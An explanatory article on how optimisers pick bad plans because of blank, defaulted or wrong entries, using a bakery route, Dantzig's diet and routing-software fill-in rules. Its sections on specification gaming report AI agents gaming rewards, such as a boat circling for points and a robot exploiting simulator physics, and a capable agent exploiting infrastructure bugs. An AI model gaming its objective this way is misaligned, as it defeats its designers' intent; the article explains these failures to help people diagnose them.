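# How optimisers exploit missing and wrong entries in their model of the environment

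## What an environment model is and how it can be incomplete

An optimiser is any procedure that searches for the plan with the best score, such as a program that divides farmland between crops or an agent that has learned a video game by trial and error. It searches an environment model rather than the world itself. The model consists of everything about the world that people have specified or the optimiser has learned, including limits, figures such as distances and prices, and rules for what follows from an action. A plan can score well in the model and fail in the world. Since the optimiser picks the highest-scoring plan it finds, an error that raises a bad plan's score can cause the optimiser to recommend that plan.

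### The parts of an optimisation problem

Suppose a bakery has one van that delivers bread each morning to shops at the station, the school, the market and the harbour, and the owner wants the quickest round. According to NEOS's *Guide to Optimization*, a reference for users of optimisation software, the first step is to write a model that states the variables, the objective and the constraints. The decision variables are the unknowns that the optimiser may set, which here are the order of the stops and the time the van leaves. The objective is the quantity the optimiser maximises or minimises, in this case the total minutes of driving. Constraints are conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. The van must visit each shop once, for example, and the school must get its bread before eight. A constraint on a single variable is called a bound, such as the requirement that the van leave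 no earlier than five, when the ovens finish.

Gurobi, which sells optimisation software, adds "parameters and data" to the list of parts. These are the entries, single values such as a distance, duration, price or capacity. If every road takes equally long in both directions, the model needs ten driving times for the bakery and its four shops.

Solving the problem is a separate job. NEOS describes a solver as taking one instance of a model, applying its method and returning a result. The solver can't check the ten driving times against the actual roads.

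Now suppose one of the ten times, from the market to the harbour, is blank, and the software reads the blank as zero. A river runs between the two shops, and the drive over the nearest bridge actually takes 40 minutes. The solver picks a round that includes this leg and calculates its length as 55 minutes. This is the plan's reported value, its score under the data supplied. Its true value, its score under correct data, is 95 minutes, and the bread reaches the school after eight. Another order of stops, which avoids the river, would have taken 70 minutes and met the deadline. The solver's arithmetic was correct, but the missing time made the slower round look shorter.

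*On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) warns against assuming that a model is correct or complete. A model may make false predictions, which is why the paper refers to an agent's beliefs rather than its knowledge. It may also omit details, and much of this is deliberate and harmless. A bakery, for example, would have no use for a model that included every pothole. The harmful omissions are details that the designer thought irrelevant or never knew about.

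More effort at the design stage reduces such omissions but probably never eliminates them. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that a perfect description of an open-ended environment is generally unattainable, whether a person writes the model or a program learns it from data. They cite two old problems in artificial intelligence. The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that must hold for an action to work as usual (the bridge is open, the van has fuel, no parked car blocks the gate). The ramification problem is the difficulty of listing everything an action causes besides its intended effect. Both lists could be extended indefinitely. Saisubramanian and colleagues also give the practical reasons that people deploy systems in places unlike those where they tested them, and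 that users differ in which side effects bother them.

### Degenerate solutions

A degenerate solution, such as the 55-minute round, is a plan that scores well only because of a fault in the specification and is useless or harmful in reality. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, uses the term this way in discussing a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block upside down. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to forget, and each omission makes a degenerate solution easier to find.

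In linear programming, the branch of optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the variables, *degenerate* has a different meaning. It describes a corner of the set of acceptable plans where more constraints meet than there are variables. *Tools for LP Modeling Validation*, a guide hosted by the University of Baltimore, gives an example with two quantities, each at most one, whose sum is at most two. The best plan sets both to one and reaches all three limits, although two would be enough to determine it. Such a corner can slow a solver down or make it loop, and it makes the figures for the value of extra capacity harder to interpret, but the plan itself is still good.

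An unrealistic or unsatisfactory optimum, as operations researchers use the term, is much closer to a degenerate solution in the first sense. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in the textbook chapter *Fixing Improperly Working Models*, distinguish four bad outcomes of a solver run. The solver may break down or stop making progress. It may report that the problem is infeasible (no plan meets all the constraints) or unbounded (the score can improve forever). Or it may return an optimal solution that nobody can accept. The first three outcomes alert the user that something needs fixing because they produce no plan, but the last produces a plan labelled "optimal". McCarl and Spreen attribute such results to omitted constraints or variables, poor estimates, algebraic errors and misplaced numbers, and they remark that a mathematically consistent optimum need not be consistent with the real world.

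### Six kinds of fault

For tracing a bad plan back to its cause, it helps to sort the faults by what is wrong in the model. The bakery could suffer from any of these:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent entry | The driving time from the market to the harbour is blank |
| Default value standing in for an absent one | The software has put a zero in the blank |
| Wrong value or unit | Someone typed a 12-minute drive in hours, as 0.2 |
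| Missing bound | No earliest departure time, so the van may leave before there is bread |
| Missing cost | The bridge toll appears nowhere, so every crossing looks free |
| Missing consequence of an action | Cream cakes spoil after an hour in the van, and no rule covers this |

The first two rows are stages of one fault, linked by the rule the software uses for an absent entry. It can fill the entry with zero, a huge number or an estimate, or it can refuse to run. Refusing leaves the blank visible, but the other rules put a number in the file that a later reader cannot tell from a measured one. A zero makes the planner more likely to send the van down that road, while a huge number keeps the van off it, even if it might be the best one available.

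Wrong values and missing bounds often do their damage together. AIMMS's *A worked example*, from the documentation of a modelling package, shows this on a planning model for several farms, which decides how much land to rent, what to grow and how many cattle to keep. The example drops the limit on rented land and multiplies the price of cattle on one farm by 100, as a mix-up of units might. The farm can now rent land and keep cattle at an ever larger profit, and the problem is unbounded. Restoring the limit on rented land is enough to make the problem solvable again. The price, however, is still a hundred times too high. A modeller who stopped there would have exchanged an error message for a finite plan built on a false price, which is arguably the worse position to be in. (AIMMS does flag the price as a suspiciously large coefficient.)

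A wrong value can also produce a bad plan without any error message. In a second variant, AIMMS raises the corn yield on one farm from 128 to 7168, 56 times the correct figure, and removes the requirement for a minimum number of cattle. In the solver's optimal plan, that farm grows a great deal of corn, ships it to a neighbouring farm and sells it there for an absurd profit. Missing bounds can produce equally odd results even when every entry is correct, as George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming, found when he had a computer plan his diet.

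Missing penalties and missing consequences are harder to notice because they leave no blank cell. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle that drives fast through puddles and splashes pedestrians. If the objective is travel time, driving fast is optimal because the model has no penalty for splashing people. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) describes a similar case in which a robot must push a box across a room. The robot's model has accurate information about the box but none about the rug, so the robot may push the box over it and dirty the rug.

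An omission can also make a good action look pointless. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that autonomous vehicles in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The vehicles' model did not include the fact that edging forward startles the birds into moving. Developers later added this fact and did not have to change the objective, which was already reasonable.

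The line between a missing penalty and a missing consequence is not always sharp, but it affects the repair. If a robot registers the scratch it has just left on a wall but nothing in its model counts scratches as bad, it needs a penalty for them. If its model has no place for scratches at all, it needs a way to represent them before a penalty can be added. A missing penalty can also be hard to distinguish from a wrong entry or a wrong objective. Suppose the bakery's software ignores a toll that the bakery has to pay. If the software has a toll field set to zero, the fault is a wrong entry; if the objective has no term for tolls, one could just as well call the objective wrong.

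### Policies, rewards and simulators

The bakery's plan is a list that the driver follows from top to bottom. A robot or a game-playing program has to respond to what happens along the way, so its plan is a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each possible action) for each situation it may meet. "If the light is red, stop" would be one line of a policy for driving.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy through experience. Sutton and Barto's textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward. The agent receives this reward as it acts, and designers choose it so that high totals go with the behaviour they want. Nobody tells the agent which actions are right, so it has to try them. It also has to account for the fact that an action may bring reward only much later, through the situations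 it leads to.

Training an agent on a real robot is slow and can break the robot, so developers often use a simulator, a program that computes what would happen after each action. The simulator's code serves as the environment model, with rules for friction and collision instead of a table of driving times. As Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, simulators are also written by designers, so they too have gaps and errors.

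### A wrong objective and a wrong model

Specification gaming means satisfying the stated task while defeating its purpose. The 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduced a public list of cases, restricts the term to clear hacks, not merely mediocre solutions. The list also includes evolutionary algorithms, which breed designs by selection and may game the measure of fitness. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which a trained agent gains reward that its designers did not mean to give.

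*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

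Here the objective was wrong, but the environment was accurate. The agent trained in the game itself, where the targets came back and the points counted. Circling was the better plan by the stated measure, and OpenAI notes that it scored higher than a boat can by completing the course normally. More accurate information about the game could only have helped the agent circle more efficiently.

A satellite navigation device shows the reverse case. Its user has a sensible objective, a short or quick route, but the map may be at fault. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, collected 158 news reports, each about a different serious incident involving a navigation device or map app, and had coders trained in both geography and computer science identify what went wrong. Missing data on road characteristics, such as the surface or its current condition, contributed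 to more than 24 percent of the incidents. A route planner that has no entry for the surface cannot distinguish a dirt track from a paved road, and if the track is shorter it may send a small hire car down it. Better data would change the route without changing the objective. The percentage should be treated with caution because it describes English-language press coverage since 2010, and newspapers favour unusual accidents. Lin and colleagues also found incidents in which the device's objective did not match the kind of route the driver wanted, which is closer to the boat's problem.

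Model exploitation is choosing a plan because the environment model is wrong about the plan's consequences. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on how broadly "specification" is defined, and DeepMind's researchers have used both a wide and a narrow definition. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) used the wide one, in which the task specification includes the reward, the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards that designers add to make learning easier. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They class this as a misspecified task because the designer had made incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. By this definition, the false zero in the bakery's table is also part of the specification, and the 55-minute round games it. *How undesired goals can arise with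 correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) described specification gaming more narrowly, as exploiting a poor choice of what the system is rewarded for. Taken literally, that excludes the bakery and perhaps the sliding robot. The paper's own subject was another failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but the goal its designers intended does not.

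The wide sense is more useful for faults in data because it covers both a bad reward and a bad table of distances. Krakovna and colleagues anticipate the objection that simulator bugs are amusing but irrelevant to the real world, where there is no simulator. They answer that such a bug is only one example of a wrong assumption that an agent can exploit. The designer of a real traffic-control system might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently capable agent might discover one. The designer need not have written that assumption down and, they suggest, more likely never considered the possibility of such a flaw.

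## How a blank or wrong entry becomes the recommended plan

The diet problem, one of the oldest exercises in linear programming, is to find the cheapest mix of foods that meets a person's nutritional needs. In 1945 the economist George Stigler published an approximate answer, a diet costing $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. In 1947 a team at the US National Bureau of Standards used his data to test the simplex method, George Dantzig's new procedure for solving linear programs. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days on the calculations and found a diet costing $39.69, only 24 cents less than Stigler's. A few years later Dantzig used the same kind of model to plan his own meals, with much worse results.

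### Dantzig's diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor advised him to lose weight. He decided to let RAND's IBM 701 computer choose his food. This time he ignored cost and looked for the most filling menu with fewer than 1,500 kcal a day, because he reasoned that people on a diet are always hungry. He measured how filling a food was by its dry weight, which is its weight minus the weight of the water in it. Punched cards held the data for more than 500 foods.

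Let xⱼ be the kilograms of food j in the daily menu, dⱼ the dry weight in each kilogram, eⱼ its energy in kcal and aᵢⱼ the amount of nutrient i it contains. If bᵢ is the daily requirement for nutrient i, his description amounts to this linear program, in which Σ means a sum over all the foods:

- maximise Σ dⱼxⱼ (total dry weight)
- subject to Σ eⱼxⱼ ≤ 1,500 (energy)
- Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ bᵢ for every nutrient i
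- xⱼ ≥ 0 for every food j

The diet problem in the NEOS Guide has much the same form, except that it minimises cost and has a maximum for every nutrient and every food. Dantzig's first version had no maximum for any food or for salt.

Dantzig's wife Anne, who had agreed to cook whatever the computer chose, found most of the first menu weird but conceivable. It also included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a very weak acid and wrongly gave its water content as zero, so the model counted its whole weight as filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and dropped it from the list instead of correcting the entry.

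The second menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. The entries may have been correct, since a bouillon cube is mostly dry matter. The fault was a missing constraint, because the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The next morning Dantzig tried four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why there was no limit, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt. The people who drew up the requirements could rely on readers to have that sense, but the solver's model did not include it. Dantzig set an upper bound of three cubes a day.

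The third menu included two pounds of bran. The model again lacked a bound, either on bran or on whatever makes so much of it dangerous, and Anne doubted that her husband would make it to the hospital if he ate that much. They limited the bran. The fourth menu was almost the same, but it replaced the bran with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which had no bound either. Anne then took over. She used some good ideas from the computer's menus in a diet of her own, and Dantzig lost 22 pounds.

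Dantzig wrote this down nearly forty years afterwards, and the details vary. In *George Dantzig*, an interview on the website of the professional society INFORMS, Lustig recorded a version with "a couple of gallons" of vinegar and a limit of two cubes. *Optimized Diet*, a textbook section, gives the quantity as several litres and calls the truth of the story "not entirely out of the question". The sequence of faults is similar in Dantzig's two accounts, and the arithmetic below shows that the smaller quantity of vinegar, at least, is what such an error would produce.

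### Why the solver goes to a corner

The menus that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible region. With two foods it is a flat shape with straight edges, and with three it is a solid. In *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers and Reid, 1986), Dantzig said he pictured the region as a diamond with faces, edges and corner points. The simplex method moves along the edges from one corner to the next as long as the score improves.

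The optimiser can ignore the inside of the diamond because the objective is a weighted sum. Any point on an edge between two corners is a mixture of the two, and its score is the same mixture of their scores, so at least one of the corners scores as well or better. The same reasoning extends from edges to faces and from faces to the interior. In the geometric version, given in a lecture handout from Queen Mary University of London, all plans with a given score lie on a flat sheet. If one slides the sheet towards higher scores until it is about to leave the region, the last contact always includes a corner, though other points may tie with it.

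MIT's *Week 2 Lecture Notes* gives the exact theorem. If a non-empty region has flat sides and contains no straight line that is endless in both directions, then for every linear objective, either some corner is optimal or the score can improve without limit. The set of possible diets contains no such line because no amount of food can fall below zero.

An invented example with three foods shows the effect of a wrong entry. A kilogram of vegetables has 0.1 kg of dry weight and 250 kcal, and a kilogram of bread has 0.65 kg and 2,500 kcal. The true values for a kilogram of vinegar are 0.05 kg and 180 kcal. The only constraints are that amounts can't be negative and the total can't exceed 1,500 kcal, so the feasible region has four corners: eating nothing, or getting all 1,500 kcal from one of the three foods.

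| Corner | Amount | Dry weight, correct data | Dry weight, vinegar's water set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 kg | 0 kg | 0 kg |
| Vegetables only | 6 kg | 0.60 kg | 0.60 kg |
| Bread only | 0.6 kg | 0.39 kg | 0.39 kg |
| Vinegar only | 8.33 kg | 0.42 kg | 8.33 kg |

With correct data, a simple version of the simplex method starts from an empty plate and first increases the food with the most dry weight per kilogram, which is bread. It reaches the calorie limit at 0.6 kg. From there each kilogram of vegetables adds 0.1 kg of dry weight, but the bread that has to make way for it contains only 0.065 kg. The method therefore trades bread for vegetables until the bread runs out, and stops at 6 kg of vegetables and 0.60 kg of dry weight. (Six kilograms a day is still a great deal of vegetables. Correct entries do not supply a missing bound.)

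If vinegar's water is set to zero, its dry weight becomes 1 kg per kilogram. The method therefore starts with vinegar and follows that edge to 1,500 ÷ 180 = 8.33 kg. Swapping any of it for vegetables or bread would lower the score, so the solver stops and reports 8.33 kg of dry weight. The plan's true dry weight is 8.33 × 0.05 = 0.42 kg, about 30 percent less than the vegetables would have provided.

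An error in vinegar's entry has no effect on the plan until it is large enough to switch the whole allowance to vinegar. Vegetables give 0.1 ÷ 250 = 0.0004 kg of dry weight per kcal, so the switch happens when vinegar's entry passes 180 × 0.0004 = 0.072 kg. A fairly small mistake, 0.08 instead of 0.05, is therefore enough to produce the same 8.33 kg as the false zero.

Real diet models have more constraints and so allow more foods, but not many more. At a corner, the number of foods strictly between their lower and upper bounds cannot exceed the number of constraints other than those bounds. Stigler's problem had nine requirements and 77 foods, so the cheapest menu needs at most nine foods. The optimal menu used five: wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, beef liver and dried navy beans (Gass and Harris, 2001, *Stigler's diet problem*). With so few foods in the menu, a single bad entry can determine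 much of it.

### When the score can improve forever

In the invented example, the calorie limit eventually limits the amount of vinegar. A problem is unbounded if the solution can be changed in one direction indefinitely, improving the score at every step without breaking a constraint. In Dantzig's program, this is possible if a food has some dry weight, no upper bound and an energy entry of zero, because one could keep adding it to any acceptable menu. If every energy entry is positive, the 1,500 kcal limit restricts every food and the problem cannot be unbounded.

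This helps to explain the two quantities of vinegar in Dantzig's accounts. With water at zero and energy at 180 kcal per kilogram, the answer is 8.33 kg, or about 2.2 US gallons, which fits the couple of gallons he described to Lustig. The other quantity, 500 gallons, weighs roughly 1,900 kg. That would stay under 1,500 kcal only if the energy entry were below 1 kcal per kilogram, so either the data contained a second error or the quantity was exaggerated in retelling. If the energy entry had been exactly zero, the solver could not have returned a finite quantity.

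Whether a missing limit makes the problem unbounded depends on which direction improves the objective. A model that minimises the cost of a diet usually has an unbounded feasible region, since one can always buy more food, but positive prices keep the quantities small. The missing limit that matters is the lower one. *Optimized Diet* points out that without requiring quantities to be non-negative, a solution might contain a negative amount of carrot, which would seem to save money. If nothing else in the model limited that saving, the cost would fall forever.

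### Why each repair led to the next fault

Dantzig's repairs excluded the menu he had just received and left the other faults in place. For example, the model had lacked a salt limit since the first day. Presumably this had no visible effect until he removed vinegar, which scored better per calorie than bouillon cubes. In general, when a modeller forbids the best plan, the solver returns the best remaining one, scored by the same faulty data. If several faults make bad plans look good, they can surface one at a time.

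The change from bran to molasses shows a second reason. Dantzig remarks that the two apparently had quite similar nutritional contents. The model represents a food only as a column of numbers (its dry weight, energy and nutrients), so when a bound restricts one food, the solver makes up the difference with another that has a similar column. A limit on the property that causes the harm stays effective for longer than a limit on one food. If sⱼ is the salt in a kilogram of food j, the constraint Σ sⱼxⱼ ≤ S would have restricted bouillon cubes along with every other salty food. But it would also have needed a salt figure for each of the 500 foods, and any food with a blank that the software read as zero would not have counted towards the limit.

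However, Dantzig told Lustig that it was easy to drop a food from the problem or limit it, and that they did one or the other each day.

According to Dantzig's 1990 article, upper bounds on variables in linear programming began with the limit of three bouillon cubes. The dates allow this, since *Upper Bounds, Secondary Constraints, and Block Triangularity in Linear Programming* (Dantzig, 1955) appeared a few years after the diet. But *Upper Bounded Variables in Linear Programming* (Dantzig and Johnson, 1957) gives factory production rates and the capacity of traffic links as its examples and does not mention food. Limits were customarily imposed by adding one variable and one equation for each, which made large problems unwieldy. With 20 factories and 50 shops there are 1,000 routes, so a capacity for every route adds 1,000 equations to the original 70. Dantzig and Johnson avoided the extra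 equations with a version of the simplex method that can hold a variable at its upper bound as easily as at zero. Dantzig may well have first needed such a bound for the diet, but the evidence that it was the first in the whole field is his own recollection.

Dantzig and Johnson also note that upper bounds bring more activities into a solution, because the favoured ones can no longer meet the requirements alone. Fourer, Gay and Kernighan (2003) illustrate this in *Diet and Other Input Models*, along with the risk of adding too many restrictions. They look for the cheapest week of packaged dinners that supplies enough of four vitamins. The first optimum is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese for $88.20. They then require between 2 and 10 packages of each of the eight dinners, limit sodium to 40,000 mg and set a range for calories. No menu meets all these constraints, and the solver's last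 attempt reaches the sodium limit while still short of vitamin B2.

Raising the sodium limit to 50,000 mg gives a menu that costs $118.06. Ham, macaroni and meat loaf are at their maximum of ten packages, while chicken, fish and turkey are at their minimum of two. Only beef and spaghetti fall in between. The source calls this menu "at least a start toward a palatable diet". Its own table implies that the original macaroni plan would have contained too few calories and about 55,000 mg of sodium, which exceeds even the relaxed limit. The first model had no data on sodium or calories, so it could not account for either defect.

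The more expensive menu is the better one here. In general, adding a constraint can never improve the reported value, because any plan the new model allows was already allowed in the old one. In the invented example, dropping vinegar from the list cuts the reported dry weight from 8.33 kg to 0.60 kg but raises the true value from 0.42 kg to 0.60 kg. Anyone who chose between the two versions by reported score would therefore keep the vinegar and get the worse plan.

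### Loud and quiet failures

A failure is loud if the solver reports that the problem is unbounded or infeasible, or if the plan contains an obviously unreasonable quantity. A failure is quiet if the plan looks reasonable but is worse than one the solver could have found with better data.

An absurd quantity gets noticed only if somebody looks at it. Dantzig had to eat the diet his model produced. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was crazy, because people solve models to obtain schedules for others to follow, not for themselves. When the schedule is for others, the person who could recognise 200 bouillon cubes as a mistake may never see the data, and the modeller may never visit the kitchen. Some errors are also obvious to a person but not to a program. In *Optimized Diet*, the owner of a snack bar wants the cheapest vegetables that will bring his dishes up to official nutritional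 standards. The answer is 9.5 g of carrot, 38 g of cabbage and 290 g of pickled cucumber per dish, for seven cents. A cook would spot the problem at once, but a program that checks for impossible numbers would accept 290 g as an ordinary quantity.

A wrong entry can also cause a failure that is hard to notice. Suppose that, in the invented example, vinegar is removed from the list and someone has typed the dry weight of vegetables as 0.06 instead of 0.1. Bread then appears to give slightly more dry weight per kcal than vegetables, so the solver recommends 0.6 kg of bread and reports 0.39 kg of dry weight. The amount is plausible, and the reported value is correct because the entries for bread are correct. But the dieter gets 35 percent less dry weight than the vegetables would have given. Checking every food in the menu would not reveal the error, because vegetables are not in the menu.

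The effect of a false zero therefore depends on what the entry measures. A zero for something that counts against a food, such as water, energy, price or salt, makes the food look better than it is and may put it in the plan, where someone can notice it. A zero for something that counts in the food's favour, such as vitamin content, may keep a good food out, and the plan shows no sign of the error. The same problem arises in routing software when a distance is missing.

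Even carefully measured data can contain errors that are hard to notice. In Stigler's discussion of what counts as an apple, 100 g contain anywhere from 2.0 to 20.8 units of vitamin C depending on the variety, so one entry for "apple" will be far off for some of them. The list can also omit foods entirely. A 2025 post on the blog Conversable Economist quotes Stigler's admission that his list left out almost all fresh fruit and many cheap, nutritious vegetables, and that a fuller list would certainly have lowered the cost. The post warns that errors less vivid than Dantzig's can leave a plan deeply flawed in ways that are not obvious.

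Dantzig told Lustig that the most invalid criticism of optimisation was that uncertain data make it pointless, although he also thought that everyone should be working on planning under uncertainty. The invented example partly supports him, because any entry for vinegar's dry weight up to 0.072 leads to the right menu. A plan can also be useful without being the best. But you cannot tell from the reported value whether the errors in a particular data set are within such a margin.

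An upper bound can remove the alarming result but leave the wrong entry in place, as the restored land limit does in AIMMS's farm model. Suppose the false zero for vinegar's water stays in the data, but a modeller caps vinegar at 0.1 kg a day. The solver then recommends 0.1 kg of vinegar and 5.93 kg of vegetables, and the true dry weight is only about two grams below the best possible. The cap removes nearly all the harm, but it also removes the absurd quantity that would have led someone to the wrong entry.

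Besides the plan, a solver can report how much the score would change if a limit were slightly looser, and the error still shows up in these figures. In the NEOS Guide's example, milk and bread both reach their maximum of ten servings, and the figures correctly show that higher limits would make the menu cheaper. For the capped vinegar, the figure is a gain of 0.93 kg of dry weight for every extra kilogram allowed, but with correct data it would be a loss of 0.02 kg. A modeller who trusted the figure and raised the cap would get more vinegar, a higher reported value and a less filling diet.

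## Routing with missing distances

Dantzig's data source already contained the false zero for vinegar. In route planning, as in the bakery example, the software often creates a false zero by replacing a missing distance with 0.

### How a distance matrix is built

Routing software looks up the distance from one place to another in a distance matrix, a table with a row for each starting place and a column for each destination. Many programs use a second table of the same shape for driving times. For n places, there are n(n − 1) entries to fill, besides the zeros on the diagonal for the distance from each place to itself.

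A delivery business usually starts with a list of addresses. A lookup service converts each address to a latitude and longitude (geocoding). A map service then moves each point to the nearest road (snapping) and calculates a route for every pair. In an example from the documentation for OSRM, an open-source routing engine, the drive from Friedrichstraße to Torstraße in Berlin is 1,887 metres and the drive back is 1,824, so the two directions need separate entries. The points are only about 1,500 metres apart in a straight line. According to the documentation, each distance is for the fastest route, which isn't always the shortest.

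In *non complete graph as map for vrp with or tools*, Mathmeeeeen asked how to enter a missing road in the distance matrix for OR-Tools, Google's optimisation library. The answer was that each entry holds the length of the shortest path between two places, whether or not a road joins them directly. If the only way from A to C runs through B, the entry for A to C is the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, and leaving it blank omits a known distance.

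### Where entries go missing

The address lookup can fail first, for example because a street is misspelt. Suppose a program makes the easy mistake of storing each failed lookup as latitude 0, longitude 0. All the failed addresses then share one spot in the Atlantic off West Africa, and any later distance calculation will correctly give zero metres between them.

A point can also have correct coordinates but no usable road. *[6099] Unable to compute a distance/duration matrix* describes an attempt to estimate travel times between random points in French municipalities, where some points fell inside a military base or a closed racing circuit. One such point usually leaves a whole row or column of the matrix blank. In *Matrix Returning NULL for several points*, a user calculated routes from 6 hubs to 1,500 destinations and got 30 blanks, because five destinations had no result from any hub.

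In other cases the road exists but the map service fails to report it. A user of Valhalla, another open-source routing engine, wrote in *Mismatch between /route and /sources_to_targets APIs for "auto" costing model* that about 1–2 percent of US stops were unavailable in matrix calculations, although single routes to them worked. According to TomTom's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its matrix service cancels a calculation after roughly 30 seconds, and the error for the affected cell includes the code NO_ROUTE_FOUND. A program that reads only the code would treat the road as missing. TomTom's *Matrix Routing v2 API* also requires all the points in some larger matrices to fit in a box 400 km square, and marks some cells as out of region if they don't.

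Google's *Get a route matrix* gives a limit of 625 entries per request, so a full distance matrix for 100 places takes at least 16 requests, and losing one of them can leave 625 blanks. One version of the service sends the entries in no fixed order, each with the numbers of its origin and destination. A program that ignored those numbers would have no blanks but would put real distances in the wrong cells. Errors can also apply to single entries, and Google's *Method*, a reference page for the same function, warns developers to request the status field because otherwise "all messages will appear to be OK".

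Even a correct reply can be ambiguous. In *google routes api is not returning distancemeters field* (2023), a developer asked Google's service for the distance between two points a few metres apart. The reply showed a route that took zero seconds but had no distance field. The field is also absent when there is no route, according to Google's *RouteMatrixElementCondition*. A program that treats a missing distance as zero is therefore right about the two nearby points, but it also assigns zero distance to places that can't be reached, such as an island without a ferry. To tell the cases apart, it has to check the separate field that shows whether a route exists.

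Finally, a business may add a customer after it has built the matrix. The new customer has coordinates but no row or column.

### Four fill-in rules in real software

When a distance is missing, routing software can use zero, use a huge number, estimate the distance or refuse to run. Version 0.4.3 of v2rmp's *rmpca*, an open-source route planner, requests a matrix of distances and times from Valhalla and stops with an error if the request fails or the reply contains no table. But if a cell lacks a distance or a time, the code substitutes 0.0 for the missing value, and if a cell is empty, it substitutes 0.0 for both. If a place is outside the matrix, such as a customer added later, one routine in the same file that chooses the next stop treats the distance as infinite, while the routine that tries to shorten the finished route treats it as zero.

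The advice to use a huge number comes from the forum of jsprit, an open-source routing library. The user who started the thread *Not complete cost matrix* had 236 stops, but only the distances from each stop to its eight nearest. Version 1.6.2 crashed because it tried to calculate the missing distances from coordinates that the user hadn't supplied. A reply recommended entering a value for every pair of stops, using "a huge number or so" where the real value was unknown. The user chose 9,999,999,999. PyVRP, another routing library, does this by default, giving every missing link the value MAX_VALUE unless the user chooses a smaller number.

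If the user supplies no distance matrix, the solver described in reinterpretcat's *Routing data* (documentation without a version number) estimates distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere between two points of known latitude and longitude. Nextmv's *Distance matrix* describes the same default in a commercial product.

The reinterpretcat solver also returns an error instead of running in some cases. It returns E1503 if the user identifies places only by their position in a matrix but supplies no matrix, because it then has no coordinates to estimate from. It returns E1504 if the number of places doesn't match the size of the matrix, which can happen when someone adds a customer later. GraphHopper's *Compute a matrix* describes version 1.0.0 of the company's matrix service, which lets users choose between an immediate error and a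 matrix with explicit blanks, along with lists of the points and pairs that failed.

One program can contain several of these rules, and a small change in the input may switch between them. According to PyVRP's reference manual, a link that the user hasn't entered gets a huge duration, but in version 0.8.1 a link entered with a distance and no duration gets a duration of zero. The Python package described in *Solver-agnostic VRP modeling library* uses straight-line distances if it has no travel data. Once the user enters any, even a single distance, the package treats every missing pair as infinitely far apart.

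### Four locations and one blank

An invented example with a depot D and three stops shows how much the rule matters. The distances are the same in both directions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| **A** | – | 12 | 18 |
| **B** | 12 | – | 9 |

A van has to leave D, visit each stop once and return. Ignoring direction, only three tours are possible:

- D-A-B-C-D: 10 + 12 + 9 + 14 = 45
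- D-A-C-B-D: 10 + 18 + 9 + 20 = 57
- D-B-A-C-D: 20 + 12 + 18 + 14 = 64

Suppose first that the distance from A to C is missing and the software reads the blank as zero. The calculated length of the second tour drops from 57 to 39 and that of the third from 64 to 46, while the first, which doesn't use that road, stays at 45. The solver therefore picks the second tour, D-A-C-B-D, with a calculated length of 39. The van actually drives 57, 27 percent more than the shortest tour.

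The method in v2rmp's code makes the same choice. It starts by going to the nearest remaining stop each time, so from D it goes to A, and from A it prefers C at a false 0 to B at 12. It then tries to shorten the route by reversing parts of it. Every reversal would make the tour longer or leave its length unchanged, so D-A-C-B-D stands. (The other entries do expose the error: with A and C zero apart, the van could get from D to C in 10 by way of A, yet the matrix gives 14 for that trip. An audit can look for such contradictions.)

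Now suppose that the distance from A to B is missing instead, and the software reads it as a million. Both tours that use this road now have computed lengths of over a million. The solver again recommends D-A-C-B-D, but this time it reports a length of 57, which is what the van actually drives. Checking the plan against the odometer would therefore not reveal the error. The shorter tour of 45 is absent from the plan, just as the mistyped vegetables were absent from the dieter's menu.

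Both rules can also be harmless. The table gives the results for each blank, along with estimates that assume straight-line distances of 15 between A and C and 10 between A and B.

| Rule | A to C blank (really 18) | A to B blank (really 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Reports 39, drives 57 | Reports 33, drives 45 |
| A million | Reports 45, drives 45 | Reports 57, drives 57 |
| Straight line | Reports 45, drives 45 | Reports 43, drives 45 |
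| Refusal | No plan | No plan |

If a missing distance is recorded as zero, the optimiser can choose the wrong tour only if the best tour avoids that road. If the best tour uses the road, the optimiser still chooses correctly, but the reported distance is too short, which could matter if a driver's shift depends on it. Recording the missing distance as a huge number can change the choice only if the best tour uses the road.

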